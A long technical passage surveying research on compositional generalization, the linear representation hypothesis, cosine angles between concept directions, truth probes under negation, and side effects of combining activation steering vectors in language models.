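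Training on the exception itself can cause errors elsewhere. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* (Cheng and Lippl, 2026) studies this with rankings. In one version, a model learns that item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 3, and so on to item 9, plus the exception that item 6 beats item 4. Items 4, 5 and 6 now form a loop, as in rock-paper-scissors. Item 3 should still beat item 7, since neither is in the loop.

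A model without pair features can learn a ranking but not the loop, while one with only pair features can memorize the loop but can't infer anything about new pairs. A model with both separate and pair features can learn the ranking and the loop, but the exception distorts the ranking. Ranks within the loop tend to reverse, which lowers the items before it and raises the items after it. If the pair features are strong enough, the model ranks item 7 above item 3. Without the exception, kernel models with at least some separate features never make this kind of error.

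Penalizing large weights also makes these errors more likely. This matters for language models because developers often limit weight changes during finetuning so that a model doesn't lose existing abilities. Cheng and Lippl finetuned Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to predict which of two sports teams or poker hands would probably win. The models generally did better than chance on new pairs from the same side of the loop. On pairs across the loop, their accuracy was much less consistent and sometimes fell below 50%. When Cheng and Lippl trained only the final linear layer, increasing the penalty eventually made the model systematically wrong about items 3 and 7, as the theory predicts.

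So after learning an exception, a model can get an unrelated case wrong. Checking only the exception and the original training examples would miss this error. The tests used artificial rankings, so it's unclear how large the effect would be for safety rules.

### Building in the right kind of interaction

A model could also extend an interaction correctly to unseen combinations if its design limits how complex the interaction can be. *Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that parts of the same concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, moving only the front half of a car destroys the car, but moving the whole car leaves the street intact.

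Brady and colleagues define orders of interaction for the function that generates data from concepts. With no interaction, different concepts affect different parts of the output, such as different pixels. With first-order interaction, they may affect the same pixel, but their contributions add. Second-order interaction also allows products of two quantities from different concepts. They prove that a model that separates the concepts on its training data also handles all new combinations of them, provided that the model and the generating function are both smooth and invertible and that neither has interactions above second order between concepts.

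The proof works because a polynomial of limited degree is fully determined by its values in a small region. Suppose the danger from the two household chemicals is c × a × b, where a and b are now amounts. We could find c from examples with small amounts of both, and the formula would then give the danger of large amounts. If every example contains only one chemical, the product is always zero and c could be anything. The theorem excludes this case by requiring training data that fill a region in which the concepts vary together. The yes/no examples in the four-rule test don't meet this condition.

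Brady and colleagues also built a Transformer-based autoencoder with penalties on interactions and the amount of information in its code. On simple scenes, the penalties raised a score for separating objects from 80.5 to 93.7 out of 100. They did not test new combinations, and they acknowledge that enforcing the theorem's conditions outside the training data raises further practical problems. The result is therefore mainly useful for identifying what a successful model would need.

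Separation does seem to help in some language tasks. In *Disentangled Sequence to Sequence Learning for Compositional Generalization*, Zheng and Lapata (2021) changed a model to re-encode its input at each output step. Its representations became more separate, and it generalized better in translation and in converting sentences to formal meanings. *When Does Disentanglement Enable Compositional Generalization?*, a 2026 paper, gives a theoretical reason. It derives a bound on the error for new combinations that includes a penalty, which increases with the information shared between the parts of the hidden state that represent individual words and the relations between them.

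The paper tests this on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands into actions (unrelated to the image model of the same name). As *Equivariant Transduction through Invariant Alignment* (2022) explains, in the "jump" test a model is trained on "jump" alone and on other verbs with modifiers, then tested on commands such as "jump twice". With four support examples, the model with separated parts scored 99.2%, and a similar model without them scored 38.3%. But the first model also received extra labels during training and a grammar-based procedure for breaking up commands at test time, so the gain may not come from separation alone. The paper also reports a correlation of about 0.9 between separation and accuracy, based on only four tests. Four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers would show a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about 10% of the time.

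The paper attributes failures on SCAN to poor representations rather than a lack of examples, but an earlier experiment makes this hard to accept as a general explanation. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) first trained a Transformer on 50 verbs with 200 examples each, then froze its encoder and decoder so that training on the original SCAN data could change only the word embeddings and the output layer. The model scored nearly perfectly on the test, but did very poorly when that training could change all its weights. More varied training can therefore teach an ordinary model to recombine verbs, provided later training doesn't undo it. In any case, SCAN contains no exceptions like the clinician's, because "twice" does the same thing to every verb.

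*TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* proposes a model with more of the structure built in. The model represents an object by multiplying a vector for each role, such as color, by a vector for its value, such as red, and adding the products. Because the role vectors are perpendicular, the model can recover or replace one role's value without changing the others. When combinations such as red squares were missing from training, a single layer of this kind had lower error than a single layer of ordinary attention or a residual network.

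Some of these tests included fairly simple interactions between factors. The researchers added the sum of size and position to the input as an extra value, and for shape and color they added a linear mixture. The layer also received the correct factors directly instead of extracting them from images. The results are promising for replacing one property of an object while keeping the rest, but an exception needs one concept to cancel the effect of another, which a sum or linear mixture of the two doesn't do.

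## What the angle between two concept directions shows in a language model

The theory in the last two sections starts from a known list of factors. A language model has no such list, so researchers choose a concept, estimate a direction for it from example texts, and often report the cosines between directions as evidence that the model represents the concepts separately. This evidence is weaker than it looks because random directions in a large model are also nearly perpendicular, the angle depends on the choice of coordinates, and probes can recover concepts perfectly even when their directions are far from perpendicular.

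### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers usually justify working with directions by citing the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word vectors, where the vector for "queen" lies close to the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female shift. By the count of Lee and colleagues, 2 new papers used the term in 2022 and 447 did in 2025. The name covers at least three claims about an activation h:

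| Version | Claim | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear reading | Some score w·h + b tells whether the concept is present | Accurate probes |
| Linear change | Adding a vector v to h changes the concept in the model's output | Steering |
| Storage as a sum | h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + …, where zᵢ is the amount of concept i | Sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild activations from a few vectors at a time |

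None of these claims requires the directions to be perpendicular.

Lee and colleagues doubt that the hypothesis, as most papers use it, is testable. Known counterexamples refute the claim that all features are directions, but no counterexample can refute the claim that some are. The same feature can also seem to be a direction or not, depending on how researchers define it. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were only 62 to 75% accurate, which looked like evidence of nonlinear storage. Linear probes for whether the piece was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

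Their remedy is to state the hypothesis for a single model, layer, feature and dataset, with a tolerance for errors, and to test separately whether the feature can be read from the activations and whether the model uses it. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue that such claims also need a rule for when two sets of activations count as the same representation. This rule matters most for angles, because a change of coordinates can change an angle without changing what the model computes.

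### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

If two vectors each have d coordinates, chosen at random to be +1/√d or −1/√d, both have length 1. Their cosine is therefore their inner product, which is a sum of d random signs divided by d. The sum is typically about √d in size, so the cosine is about 1/√d. For Llama-3.1-8B, where d = 4,096, that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees.

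Large cosines between random directions are extremely rare in high-dimensional spaces. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) uses the standard bound that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2). For μ = 0.1 and d = 4,096, this is less than three in a billion. Ten thousand random directions form about 50 million pairs, and the chance that every pair is within six degrees of a right angle is at least 87%. Directions with no meaning would therefore pass a loose test of orthogonality.

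A small cosine can be evidence that two concepts are related. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) builds vectors for personality traits such as conscientiousness in Llama-3.1-8B by averaging the difference in activations over 200 contrasting pairs for each trait. An average cosine of 0.08 or 0.09 between vectors like these would suggest a slight connection between the traits, because it would be at least five times the typical chance value, even though the vectors would be almost perpendicular, at about 85 degrees.

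The chance value of 1/√d is too low for many comparisons because it assumes that activations vary equally in all directions. They did not in the untrained image encoder, whose concept vectors had an average absolute cosine of 0.32. A fairer baseline shuffles the labels and recomputes the directions from the same activations. Lee and colleagues describe a study with a similar baseline, which compared how well a linear pattern fitted attributes such as gender and age with how well it fitted randomly reassigned attributes.

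### Perpendicular in which coordinates?

A change of coordinates can make any linearly independent set of concept vectors perpendicular, and if we adjust the next layer's weights to match, that layer computes exactly what it did before. In a 4,096-dimensional layer, such a set can include up to 4,096 concepts. For example, the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1) meet at 45 degrees. If we rewrite each activation (x, y) as (x − y, y), a is still (1, 0) but b becomes (0, 1), so the two are perpendicular.

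We can get the same result by keeping the coordinates and changing the inner product. Replace the usual u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ with

u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂.

For a and b this gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. In matrix form it is uᵀMv, where M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

Yao and colleagues show that all three versions of the hypothesis still hold after any invertible change of coordinates. But only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling preserve angles. Probes and steering vectors also change in different ways. Suppose a probe and a steering vector are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. If we double the first coordinate of every activation, the steering vector becomes (2, 1), while the probe has to become (½, 1) to keep giving the same scores. Their cosine is now 0.8, although the model's behavior hasn't changed.

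A transformer's attention heads already allow some freedom to change coordinates. Each head compares a query vector with key vectors by taking inner products. Multiplying every key by an invertible matrix and every query by the inverse of its transpose leaves these inner products unchanged, so the angle between two keys can change without changing what the model computes. Rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding word order, restrict this freedom without removing it.

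This particular freedom doesn't affect the residual stream, where researchers usually measure concept directions. One could also object that training produces one specific set of weights, so its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this but argue that any broader conclusion requires showing that the angles recur across training runs.

Park, Choe and Veitch tried to choose the inner product in a principled way. They define concepts by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen", and call two concepts causally separable if each can vary without changing the other. For example, a word's gender can change while its language stays the same. Their causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They estimate it from the inverse covariance matrix of the vectors that the model assigns to its output words.

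The toy vectors show why this can work. If each word's vector contains independent random amounts of a and b, each with variance 1, the covariance matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse is the matrix M that made a and b perpendicular. According to Lee and colleagues, gender, English-to-French translation and country-to-capital relations were perpendicular to one another under this inner product in LLaMA-2-7B.

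Later work by Golechha and others weakened this evidence. Random concepts are also nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and dividing out the covariance can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even when the concepts are not separable. A follow-up on hierarchies had a similar problem when it found that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" was nearly perpendicular to "animal". Replacing "animal" with a random vector r of the same length gives a cosine of about −0.71, which makes the real result look impressive only because the difference now contains −r and so can't be perpendicular to r.

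The theory also covers only the last layer, just before the model chooses a word. In most experiments, the clearest linear structure appears in the middle layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open problem.

### Storing a concept and reading it

Suppose the vectors a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1) represent the concepts "cat" and "happy". Using a as the probe for "cat" would give 1 for both vectors and so confuse the concepts, as with the overlapping red and square directions in the first section. The probe (1, −1) instead gives 1 for a, 0 for b and 1 for their sum. The probe (0, 1) gives 0, 1 and 1, which correctly identifies "happy". Both probes are perfectly accurate even though the concept directions are 45 degrees apart and the probes are 135 degrees apart.

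Garg and colleagues use a similar picture to make the general point that each concept's probe has to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' storage vectors. The storage vectors don't have to be perpendicular to one another. The causal inner product connects the two kinds of vector, since multiplying a and b by M gives the two probes, (1, −1) and (0, 1).

The angles can be much more extreme. Suppose a model stores concept i as cᵢ + 3p and reads it with the probe cᵢ + 3q, where p, q and all the cᵢ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Any two storage vectors then have a cosine of 0.9, and each has a cosine of only 0.1 with its own probe. Yet every probe gives 1 for its own concept and 0 for the others, because 3p and 3q add nothing to the inner product of a storage vector with a probe.

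This arrangement needs long vectors, which make readings more sensitive to noise. For two storage vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, exact probes must have length 1/sin θ, which is 1.4 at 45 degrees and 5.8 at 10 degrees. Garg and colleagues prove that if the storage vectors and probes all have length close to 1 and the readings are nearly exact, different concepts must have nearly perpendicular directions. So near-orthogonality makes reading more robust to noise, but reading is possible without it. Exact right angles were necessary in the theorem for image encoders because it required every valid training set to produce the same readout.

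The number of dimensions a layer needs also depends on how many concepts can be present at once. Suppose a model has m concepts and at most k are present in any text. For linear probes to read them all, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k² log m, so doubling k roughly quadruples it. More complicated decoders need only about k log(m/k) dimensions.

Truth directions show the same gap between probing and steering that Sadeghi and Becker measured. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) estimated truth directions in LLaMA-2-13B from statements about cities, then added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words. The direction computed by subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones moved the model's answers 77% of the way from those it gave to false statements to those it gave to true ones. The direction from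 logistic regression, a standard way to train probes, moved them only 13% of the way. The two directions were about equally accurate as probes on these statements.

Further training can also change a concept's direction while leaving the concept readable by a probe. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained further by reinforcement learning on math problems. Probes separated reasoning questions from factual ones perfectly in both versions, but the average cosine between the original and new directions was only about 0.45. That is well above the chance value of 0.03 for 1,024 dimensions, but a probe or steering vector from the original version may no longer fit the new one. A classifier that used only the questions' words was also 96% accurate, so the direction may partly track vocabulary.

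### Truth and the word "not"

Truth is a good test of combination because logic determines the right answer. Researchers train a probe on plain statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and test it on the same statements with "not" added. Levinstein and Herrmann reported in 2023 that earlier probes failed this test. Later studies mostly measure success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that the probe scores every false statement above every true one.

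Marks and Tegmark followed the directions from false to true statements through the layers of LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the directions for plain and negated statements were opposite. Around layer 12 they were roughly perpendicular, and in later layers they lined up.

Someone who looked only at layer 12 might conclude that the model stores two separate kinds of truth. Marks and Tegmark suggest instead that it has two features, truth and something like "close association". Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not", so association agrees with truth in plain statements and opposes it in negated ones. If truth contributes ±u and association ±v, with u and v perpendicular, the direction from false to true is u + v for plain statements and u − v for negated ones. The cosine between these two directions is

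(|u|² − |v|²) / (|u|² + |v|²).

The cosine is −0.8 when v is three times as long as u, 0 when they are equally long, and 0.8 when u is three times as long as v. The right angle in the middle layers can therefore result from two equally strong features that plain and negated statements share.

In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) found a similar pair of directions in several models, one for truth in general and one that reverses under negation. Their classifier, trained on both plain and negated statements, correctly classified 94 to 95% of lies and honest answers across 52 more realistic scenarios, compared with 79% for logistic regression. This is good evidence that training on both kinds of statement helps a probe transfer.

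The two-dimensional picture may describe only some layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on plain statements from layer 4, but their AUROC on negated statements was near 0 in layers 4 to 10. They transferred well to negated statements from the middle layers on. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about 33% at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained more than the reversing direction in later layers.

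A statement in this test is false if either the city is not in the named country or the sentence contains "not", but not both. This is the "exactly one" rule from the previous section, so no linear readout of those two features can express it. A linear probe can succeed in later layers only because the model has already computed the combined result and stored it. The angle between the original features wouldn't show whether the model does this.

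Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that failures on negation come from the models more than from the probes. They trained four kinds of probe on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions:

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat or instruct | 4 of 6 |
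| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The trend fits their argument, but they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which only requires doing better than chance. They also tested only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two truth features equally strong in the instruct version. A later layer might have given better results.

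### Joined statements and counting

Truth probes usually do better on statements joined by "and" than on statements joined by "or". Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on single statements in Llama-3.1-8B beat chance on both kinds, and did clearly better on "and" statements for three topics. Poulis and colleagues also found that probes transferred well to "and" statements about cities.

"And" and "or" statements are easier tests than negation, because a probe that only added up the truth of a statement's two parts would have a perfect AUROC on each type separately. True "and" statements have two true parts and false ones have at most one, while true "or" statements have at least one true part and false ones have none. But the two types need different thresholds, and AUROC doesn't test the threshold. When only one part is true, the sum is the same for both types, although only the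 "or" statement is true.

A probe that read only the second part of an "and" statement would still do fairly well. In Marks and Tegmark's data, each part is true about 71% of the time, so that half of the joined statements are true, and such a probe would have an AUROC of about 0.79. A high score on "and" statements therefore doesn't show that the model has combined the two parts, whereas success on both plain and negated statements does require combining the negation with the rest of the statement.

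Counting is harder because the model has to keep track of intermediate results. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements partly separated the true ones from the false ones, with an AUROC of 0.82. A probe trained on lists of two cities, where the model can compare the two facts directly, scored only 0.57 on the lists of five. The longer sentences may explain some of the drop.

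The wording of the prompt also changed the probes' directions. When the researchers put "Is the following correct?" before a statement, the truth probes for single facts, negations and "and" statements became almost perpendicular to the probes trained without the question. Both sets of probes were trained for the same concept on the same statements, so a right angle between two probes doesn't show that they detect different things. At some layers, the probes trained without the question did much worse on prompts that included it.

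One possible explanation is that a probe picks up several truth directions at once. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that some directions apply to all domains, some to a few and some to only one. It tests this on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical statements. A probe trained on one domain may mix a general direction with a domain-specific one, and its angle to another probe would depend on the mixture.

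### Concepts without a single direction

Some concepts have no single direction to measure. Lee and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. Moving one day ahead on a circle is a rotation, so the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Tuesday to Wednesday. The steps cannot all add the same vector v, because seven steps return to the starting point, so 7v would be zero. Then v would also be zero, and all seven days would share one activation.

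A linear readout can still identify each day, because a straight line can separate any one of seven evenly spaced points on a circle from the rest. Because a circle lies in a plane, comparing two concepts represented as circles means comparing their planes, which generally takes more than one angle. Other studies report spirals for numbers in addition problems and for the periodic table. In a recurrent network, an older type of language model, token positions formed concentric layers, which differ in distance from the center rather than in direction.

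Linear structure can also be missing between concepts that a model has learned well. One study found that a linear map could connect a country to its capital in a model but not a company to its CEO, although the model had learned both relations. Later work linked the difference to how often the pairs occur together in the training data, as linear maps tended to appear for frequent pairs but not for rarer ones.

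## Steering several behaviors at once, and predicting side effects

A developer who wants a model to be concise, cautious and polite at the same time can add a steering vector for each behavior. If the vectors are perpendicular, adding one leaves the activation's inner products with the others unchanged, which suggests that the behaviors won't interfere with each other. Experiments on a few chosen behaviors mostly support this, but when researchers measured dozens of behaviors together, side effects were common and the angles between the vectors predicted them poorly.

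### Three ways a sum can fail

With steering vectors v₁, v₂, … and strengths α₁, α₂, …, adding all of them at one layer gives

h′ = h + Σ αᵢvᵢ.

Steering vectors can differ greatly in length, and adding them at equal strengths lets the longest dominate the sum. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) compared vectors for several personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B. The longest was 2.8 times as long as the shortest at layer 7 and 1.4 times as long at layer 14, and the trait with the longest vector varied by layer. Rescaling all the vectors to length 1 keeps any one from dominating because of its length, though equal lengths don't guarantee equally strong effects on the output.

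Vectors can also overlap. Adding two vectors of length 1 with cosine c moves the activation by 1 + c along each. At layer 14 of the same model, the vectors for concise and expert tones had a cosine of −0.45, so adding both would move the activation by 0.55 along each. Raising both strengths to 1.82 would restore the intended movement, but a larger push is more likely to damage the text. If one of these vectors were 2.8 times as long as the other, the movement along the shorter one would be 1 − 2.8 × 0.45 = −0.26, which is in the wrong direction. The vectors for casual and empathetic tones had a cosine of 0.46, so adding both would move the activation by 1.46 along each, more than intended.

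Even when steering vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles, later layers can mix their effects. For a small push, the change in a behavior is approximately the inner product of the push with a sensitivity vector, which points in the direction at this layer that raises the behavior's score fastest. Suppose the steering vectors for thoroughness and for admitting uncertainty are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their sensitivity vectors are (1, −0.5) and (0.5, 1). Then a small push toward thoroughness also raises the score for admitting uncertainty by about half as much, while a small push toward admitting uncertainty lowers the score for thoroughness by about half as much as it raises its own.

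| Vector added | Change in thoroughness | Change in admitting uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1 | +0.5 |
| Admitting uncertainty | −0.5 | +1 |
| Both | +0.5 | +1.5 |

The steering vectors are perpendicular and each raises its own behavior, but each also changes the other behavior, and in opposite directions.

The last row is right only if the two effects add, which is a safe assumption only for small pushes. Suppose the activation starts at (0, 0) and a later unit outputs the amount by which the sum of the activation's two coordinates exceeds 1, or 0 if it doesn't. Either push alone leaves this unit at 0, but both together raise it to 1. Testing the vectors one at a time would miss this effect.

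### Behaviors that combine well

In earlier work, summing steering vectors for several safety-related concepts at one layer mostly failed, while adding vectors for two formatting instructions at separate layers worked. Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, tested whether the choice of layer and strength explains the difference. They steered four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters toward a different language, shorter answers and fewer refusals. They added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone, which in Llama-3.1-8B was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two.

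The overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for each behavior and for the relevance of the answer, which penalizes uneven results. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25. On average, steering language and refusal together beat written instructions for the same behaviors in all four models. Steering language and conciseness together generally did worse than instructions, and the results varied more between languages. Steering all three behaviors beat instructions, but the results varied even more.

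The cosines between the three kinds of vectors were close to zero in nearly all layers. The language and conciseness vectors overlapped slightly in late layers, and Kang and colleagues suggest that this is why they combined less reliably. They also found that adding the refusal vector in Qwen2.5-32B reduced success only for German and Russian, the two languages whose vectors overlapped most with it in late layers.

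This is fairly weak evidence that the angle matters, and Kang and colleagues call it preliminary. It rests mainly on two pairings, and the overlap is in later layers than those where they added the vectors. The comparison with written instructions also favors the refusal pairing, because the models often refused even when told not to. A request for a short answer in German is easier to follow, so steering must perform better to match it. The results do show that separately estimated vectors can work together without further training, given suitable layers and strengths.

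Vectors for personality traits also combine well. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made vectors for both ends of each of the Big Five personality traits, which include extraversion and agreeableness. They gave steered models a personality questionnaire rewritten as everyday situations, and another model scored the answers. Adding the vectors for "outgoing" and "compassionate" raised both extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting "compassionate" from "outgoing" kept extraversion high and lowered agreeableness. On PersonalityBench, an external test of personality control, their method scored 9.60, almost the same as the 9.61 for fine-tuning.

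Feng and colleagues' description of the vectors as approximately orthogonal is only partly true. Vectors for opposite ends of a dimension have strongly negative cosines, and those for "nervous" and "careless" have a positive one. Some of the arithmetic relies on these overlaps. Subtracting "solitary" from "outgoing" raised extraversion more than adding "outgoing" alone, which makes sense if the two vectors point in nearly opposite directions. The effects of combining vectors can therefore be predictable even when the vectors aren't orthogonal, as long as the researcher knows how they overlap.

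Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tested all 171 pairs of 19 traits in Qwen3-8B, whereas the two studies above chose which behaviors to combine. They added both traits' steering vectors at layer 20, each at the highest strength they tested. They called a pair constructive if both traits stayed strong, dominant if one stayed strong while the other fell well below its level when steered alone, and destructive if both fell well below that level.

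Sixteen of the traits were "steerable", meaning the model showed them only weakly by default and more strongly with steering. The other three were already strong by default. Some pairs of steerable traits collapsed, but none of the 51 pairs that included a default trait did, possibly because a default trait hardly depends on its steering vector, so interference with that vector does little damage. Some of the collapses may also come from the length of the combined steering vector, since the sum of two perpendicular vectors of equal length is 41% longer than either one.

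### Methods that correct for overlap

Ghasemi and colleagues' method, ORBIT, replaces the sum with a single rotation. It gives each trait two axes, one for the average difference between texts with and without the trait, and one for the main way individual differences vary around that average. It then builds a perpendicular basis for the space these axes span, and rotates only the part of the activation inside that space.

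The direction of the rotation depends on which traits the current activation points against. Suppose two traits have the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the part of the activation in their plane is (−3, −4). It points against the first trait with a strength of 3 and the second with a strength of 4, so the target direction is (3, 4). The method rotates (−3, −4) to (3, 4), which has the same length, and doesn't change the rest of the activation. The method can then add an optional push along the traits.

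ORBIT uses a perpendicular basis, but the trait directions inside it keep their original angles. For pairs of personality traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a judge model's scores averaged 1.76 out of 10 without steering, 2.50 with plain addition and 4.03 with ORBIT. With three traits, plain addition scored 2.33 and ORBIT 3.75. The differences were smaller for conversational tones, and with three tones, plain addition did slightly better than ORBIT in two of the three models.

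These gains can't all come from handling the angles better. In a test on trait pairs in Qwen-2.5-7B, the unmodified model scored 2.13. ORBIT's rotation alone raised the score to 2.43, and adding the push raised it to 3.51, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the push. ORBIT also intervenes at every layer, while plain addition intervened at only one. For the concise and expert tones, whose vectors pointed in opposing directions, ORBIT's average score was 7.03, compared with 6.91 for the best simpler way of combining similar rotations.

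Ghasemi and colleagues also found that the vectors for the same two tones can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The choice of steering layer therefore determines how the vectors overlap, and vectors that are perpendicular at that layer may not be perpendicular a few layers later.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, address overlap more directly. They set an activation to a chosen level along each trait's direction instead of shifting it by a fixed amount. When the vectors overlap, the result depends on the order in which the levels are set. Suppose the vectors are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and a trait's level is the inner product of the activation with that trait's vector. The activation starts at (0, 0), and the goal is to set trait 1 to 1 and trait 2 to 0.

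| Order | Final activation | Trait 1 | Trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait 1, then trait 2 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Trait 2, then trait 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |

To remove this dependence, they write the part of the activation that lies in the plane of the two vectors as c₁u₁ + c₂u₂, and set c₁ and c₂ instead of the inner products. Setting c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0 gives (1, 0) in either order. The two trait vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) in these coordinates, so they are perpendicular. As the previous section explained, a change of coordinates can make any linearly independent vectors perpendicular.

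But the later layers still receive the activation in its original coordinates. Raising c₁ by 1 adds u₁, the same overlapping vector as before. The method therefore changes only how far the activation moves along each vector.

Ogasawara and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B Chat, with behaviors such as seeking power and coordinating with other AI systems. They measured how much one behavior's score varied as they changed the strength of the other. For pairs with cosines from 0.62 to 0.87, this sensitivity averaged 1.508 with plain addition and 0.827 with the new method. Most of this substantial improvement seems to come from setting levels rather than from changing coordinates. Setting the levels one after the other, without changing coordinates, gave a sensitivity of 0.975 for the behavior set first and 0.355 for the behavior set second. The average of these, 0.665, is lower than the new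 method's 0.827. The change of coordinates mainly divides the interference evenly between the two behaviors.

The new method also helped pairs of vectors with almost no overlap. The vectors for seeking wealth and preferring short-term rewards had a cosine of only 0.028, but the method reduced each score's sensitivity to the other behavior by 61% and 68%, respectively. Under plain addition, these nearly perpendicular vectors still interfered with each other. The wealth score's sensitivity to the other behavior was 0.571, not far below the 0.757 measured when wealth seeking was paired with coordination, at a cosine of 0.62.

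Ogasawara and colleagues also consider a therapy assistant that should be warm without being sycophantic. Steering a model away from sycophancy lowered its sycophancy score from 85 to 46, but also its warmth score from 61.5 to 26.5. Adding the warmth vector in the usual way raised warmth only to 30, while their method raised it to 43, still well below the original level. When they plotted the training examples along the two vectors, the region for warm but not sycophantic text was mostly empty. This is the same kind of gap as the missing red square in the first section, and changing coordinates can't supply the missing examples.

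### Measuring dozens of side effects

In all these studies, researchers mainly checked the behaviors they were trying to steer. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured what else changed. They estimated a steering vector for each of 67 behaviors, including taking initiative, showing empathy and recognizing harmful intent, in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behavior they were meant to steer.

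They recorded the results in a cross-effect matrix, with one row for each steered behavior and one column for each measured behavior. The first two rows of the thoroughness table above are a small example. To fill in a row, the researchers steered one behavior at five strengths on 96 prompts and generated four answers for each prompt and strength. A separate model then rated every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly all of them on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, they fitted a line to the scores against steering strength, and each matrix entry is the average slope across prompts. The full design needs about 128,000 answers per model.

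Steering had a statistically significant effect in 33 to 50% of the pairs tested. Steering one behavior changed 22 to 33 others on average, but the number varied widely. In Gemma-3-4B, steering initiative changed 36 other behaviors, while steering the recognition of harmful intent changed 9. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the usable range of strengths, and a few in Gemma-3-4B were close to one point or more. In a small control test, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points.

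Many of these effects follow a common pattern, which accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering that makes answers more elaborate raises initiative, depth of explanation and step-by-step help, and steering that makes them terse lowers all three. To check whether this pattern came from the list of behaviors or from the judge, the researchers applied the same scoring to unsteered answers, where the main pattern accounted for only 9 to 10% of the variance. Answer length explained at most 19% of the effects. About half of the significant effects remained largely unchanged after the researchers removed the common pattern.

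A single judge model scored the entries in each matrix. A second model agreed closely on a subset, but one human rater's scores closely matched the judge's ranking for only 4 of 15 important behaviors. The exact size of an effect is therefore less certain than the finding that side effects are widespread.

### Why angles predict side effects poorly

Side effects are often asymmetric, so the cosine between two steering vectors, which measures their overlap and is the same in both directions, can't fully predict them. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviors with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs like these.

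A symmetric measure makes the same prediction for both effects, so it gets the sign of one of them wrong. However, this doesn't fully explain why cosines do badly. A symmetric measure that got one sign right in each of these pairs and both signs right in every other pair would still be right for 87 to 91% of the effects in this group.

Actual cosines did much worse. Ong and colleagues left out one behavior at a time and predicted its effects from its cosines with the others, which explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several adjusted measures explained 22%, 23% and 19%, but the best measure differed between models, and they could only identify it after measuring the effects. They also tested whether similarity to the refusal direction predicted how steering would change refusal, using 26 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B. The correlations were between 0.01 and 0.24,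 which isn't distinguishable from zero with so few behaviors. A low cosine with the refusal direction is therefore poor evidence that a steering vector won't affect refusal.

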